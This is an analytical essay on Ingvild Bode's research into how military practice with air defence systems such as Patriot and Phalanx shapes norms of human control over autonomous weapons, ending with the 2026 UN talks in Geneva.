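
Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, then asked how norms that arise from practice interact with public debate. Bode distinguishes normality, the sense that something is ordinary because people keep doing it, from normativity, the sense that it ought to be so. The evidence comes from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts, where diplomats discuss lethal autonomous weapons. In Bode's account, participants ignored the way militaries already use weapons with autonomous functions, distanced themselves from it, or acknowledged it with approval, but did not scrutinise it.

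Approval is much stronger evidence of a norm than the other responses, because it shows that a government treats the current arrangement as good enough. A delegation that ignores Patriot may never have thought about it, and one that says existing weapons are a separate matter may sincerely believe so.

A norm in this sense is also much less than a rule of customary international law. Such a rule exists only when state practice is widespread and uniform, and states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Bode does not think that practices with autonomous weapons meet this test. So the norm, if it exists, is not legally binding, but it matters because it affects what officials, engineers and soldiers take for granted.

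### What Britain and the United States have put in writing

The report's best example of approval is an answer Lord Astor of Hever, then a defence minister, gave the British Parliament in November 2014 (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2014). Astor called meaningful human control an emerging concept that Britain was "working to define". He said that in practice, a human assesses every target and authorises every release of weapons in British operations. A human also acquires (finds) the target, except with a very few defensive systems such as Phalanx, for which a human must still authorise release.

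Taken literally, the answer means that a person assesses each target even for Phalanx, because Astor's exception covers only acquisition. That is hard to reconcile with automatic mode, unless the Royal Navy never used it or Astor counted switching it on as assessing and authorising every target that followed. If the second explanation is right, this is the process that Bode and Huelss describe, because the government was sure that Phalanx was under human control before it had finished defining human control.

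Later answers are less specific. In December 2016 Earl Howe told Parliament that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and were unlikely to for many years, if at all (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2016). This is close to what Bode calls distancing, because it treats the problem as a future one. In 2019 Howe said that human control would always be "an absolute guarantee" of oversight (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2019).

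Then in June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published a policy on military AI that was much more direct. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) quotes the ministry's view that real-time human supervision "may act as an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". The bishop asked when that would be so, and whether a person would still supervise any decision to take a life. The policy doesn't quite fit Bode and Watts's account, because they describe a norm that policymakers understand but don't state, and the ministry stated something very like it. But the word "inappropriate" also supports them, since norms concern what is appropriate. Perhaps the norm was tacit in 2021 and became less so afterwards. However, the policy concerned AI in general, so it cannot show what British officials thought about air defence in the preceding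 decades.

Bode and Watts write that US law has, since 1987, barred ballistic missile defences such as Patriot from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The law does not define the phrase. Hawley thinks the law has had very little effect on how the Army develops or operates air defence, and that the Army can meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

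The provision in this example probably never applied to Patriot. Congress wrote it for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles, and it concerns strategic defences that attack a missile in the boost or post-boost phase, soon after launch. Patriot intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. Hawley's remark is still useful as an insider's account of what the Army considers sufficient, but it is weak evidence that the Army made a legal duty meaningless.

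A newer provision does cover Patriot. The U.S. Code's *Missile Defense* chapter now reserves decisions on targeting, launch and engagement for federal officials and members of the armed forces, in defence against aircraft as well as missiles. Congress was presumably trying to keep contractors from making these decisions, since the section's heading is about privatised and subscription-based interception. Someone could also read the section as a ban on automatic mode, because a computer is neither an official nor a soldier. But it doesn't require the official to understand the system or question its output, so an operator who is only Hawley's "warm body" would probably satisfy it too.

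### Studying practices that outsiders cannot see

Two allied governments are a small group to share a norm, so Bode's AutoNorms project looked at China, Russia and Japan as well as the United States. In 2023, its researchers drew on the practices of the United States, China and Russia to argue that the UN talks had stalled. They expected that, without international rules, states' use of weapons with autonomous functions would keep shaping the quality of human control.

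Evidence from inside these militaries is scarce. Bode and Watts built their catalogue from manufacturers' marketing, ministries' press releases, think-tank reports, news coverage and existing databases. They caution that they did not see the systems tested or operated, and that information about Chinese weapons was often especially vague. They add that rules of engagement are mostly secret and change with the conflict, so a weapon may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom use.

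This is a bigger problem for a theory of practice than for a study of treaties. On Bode's account, the norm forms in design offices, training schools and control stations, which are largely closed to outside researchers. The public evidence comes from sales brochures, accidents and official statements, and each source is biased in a different way. Manufacturers, for example, have reason to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers and understate it to diplomats.

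If practice creates norms, improving practice should improve them. AutoPractices, a follow-up project that ran from 2024 to 2025, tried to change practice from below, without waiting for a treaty. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, looks beyond the moment of firing and follows human agency through the whole life of a system. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode says that starting early matters because design choices often determine whether people will be able to understand and question a system's output, and there are limits to what anyone can change once the system is in use.

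### Necessity and silence

States may automate air defence simply because missiles are fast. Several of the short-range systems in Bode and Watts's catalogue can reportedly detect and engage a target in about six seconds. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said that at such speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. States that automate because they see no alternative may still dislike doing so, and would stop if they could.

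Bode and Watts reply that the argument from speed is partly self-fulfilling, because the "need" for faster reactions creates the pressure to automate. A second answer comes from Bode and Huelss's idea of procedural norms. If an organisation judges an arrangement by whether it works, "we have to do it this way" can become the standard of what is appropriate. This is plausible, but it risks making the theory too easy to confirm. Almost any habit that suits an organisation would count as a norm, and calling it one would add little to the observation that militaries automate.

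A better test is whether the practice continues when the pressure eases or the arrangement fails. In Iraq in 2003, enemy missiles were rare, and Patriot crews mostly did not need the automatic way of operating that they had learned. They used it anyway, which suggests habit or conviction more than necessity. Afterwards, the Air Force made Patriot units ask permission before firing, even though this largely took them out of the fight. Practice can evidently restore human control as well as remove it. Bode and Watts mention the change but regard it as tactical, because it led to no wider rethinking of automation. They are right that the Army went on automating, but a military willing to sideline most of its Patriot units to get a human decision back has not simply settled on a smaller role for people.

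Silence is ambiguous for similar reasons. Bode and Watts argue that human-factors researchers knew the dangers of automation well, and that states implicitly accepted the result by carrying on regardless. But decision-makers may not have known what the researchers knew, and officials who wrongly believed that operators were in control would not have accepted a loss of control. The US Army kept promising a technical fix for Patriot's classification errors, which suggests that officials saw them as a temporary fault.

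The way governments assign blame supports the same conclusion. Iran's talk of human error over flight 752 and the reprimand recommended after the F-18 shootdown both assume that the person should have exercised judgement, which would be strange if everyone had agreed that operators were only there to watch. Bode and Watts could answer that the arrangement is convenient because the operator keeps the responsibility after losing the means to carry it out. On that view, there is a public standard that requires judgement and a working standard that leaves little room for it. This fits the evidence better than a single norm of reduced control. It also fits Bode's later observation (2025) that sufficient human control over the use of force has become a recognised principle in various international initiatives.

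### Control before the final seconds

Another objection is that the norm, even if it exists, might be reasonable. Merel Ekelhof, whose studies of military targeting Bode and Watts cite, places the decision to use force at the end of a long chain of connected processes. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, which a planning staff has already chosen and checked. If only the control exercised by whoever releases the weapon counted, the bombing would be under very little human control, yet few people would call it uncontrolled.

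Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, goes further and defends weapons that select and attack targets with no human oversight at the time. He argues that limits set beforehand on an operation and its targets can preserve both control and clear responsibility.

Bode and Watts reply that limits set in advance can fail and leave only the operator to notice, which fits the Tornado shootdown well. But earlier decisions also mattered a great deal in that case. Narrower criteria, a properly loaded friend-or-foe code or a working link to headquarters might each have saved the aircraft, even if the operators had no more time to decide. Human control at the console is necessary when planning fails, but the operator's chance of exercising it depends largely on that planning.

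Bode's more recent emphasis on design brings her position closer to Wood's, but they still disagree. Wood thinks good preparation can make a supervisor unnecessary, while Bode wants preparation that leaves the supervisor able to object. Wood's view becomes harder to accept the longer a weapon stays switched on, because a Patriot battery may run for days while the airspace around it changes by the hour.

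### What Bode and Watts want the law to require

The risk that practice will fill in the meaning of "human control" is a good reason not to leave the term vague in a treaty. A state could promise meaningful human control and then say, as Britain did in 2014, that its existing weapons already have it. Bode and Watts want new international law to make meaningful human control a positive obligation, something states must ensure, and they want human-machine interaction to be the decisive element. They set three conditions for an operator's control to be meaningful:

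- The operator understands how the system works and chooses targets, including its known weaknesses.
- The operator understands the situation well enough to judge the target.
- The operator is able to scrutinise the system's output instead of simply trusting it, for example by checking it against other sources of intelligence.

The operator must also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts call the three conditions "hard boundaries" for developing autonomous weapons. They consider rigorous training necessary but do not expect it to solve everything, because some limits on human control come from the complexity of human-machine interaction.

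Some of the conditions would be much harder to meet than others. The Army could easily have told Patriot crews in 2003 about the weaknesses it already knew of. Giving every battery a reliable picture of the airspace costs money and requires equipment, but militaries want that anyway. Scrutiny takes time, and there may be none when a weapon has six seconds to react. A strict reading of the third condition would therefore rule out automatic mode for Phalanx against a fast missile, which few navies would accept. A looser reading would let the captain scrutinise before switching the mode on, which is close to what defenders of air defence systems already say. Treaty drafters would need to choose between these readings or treat short-range defence against missiles separately.

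Bode and Watts also ask states to disclose how they use such weapons. They want researchers to study other weapons too, including counter-drone systems, "fire-and-forget" missiles and active protection systems for vehicles. In 2023 they published a report of their own on loitering munitions, expendable uncrewed aircraft that hover over an area waiting for a target and then explode into it. Disclosure may be the most useful of their proposals because it would help whether or not the theory is right. Governments would have to defend a tacit norm in public if one exists, and could otherwise show what their operators do.

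### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of weapon. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 and agreed in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The group's 2019 principles included one on human-machine interaction. The subject Bode and Watts consider decisive was therefore on the agenda before their report, though as a general principle and not as a test for existing weapons.

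By autumn 2026, going further had broad support. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had drafted a mandate for treaty negotiations, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish a year sooner. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

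The result of the conference that followed was weaker. On 21 November its members agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Most states favoured a binding one, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) stressed that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

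For air defence, much will depend on how the text defines the weapons it covers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots proposed covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs. This would include Patriot and Phalanx, although the Campaign expected systems like Phalanx to pass the test. Under the British Ministry of Defence's narrow definition of "autonomous", the test would not apply to either weapon.
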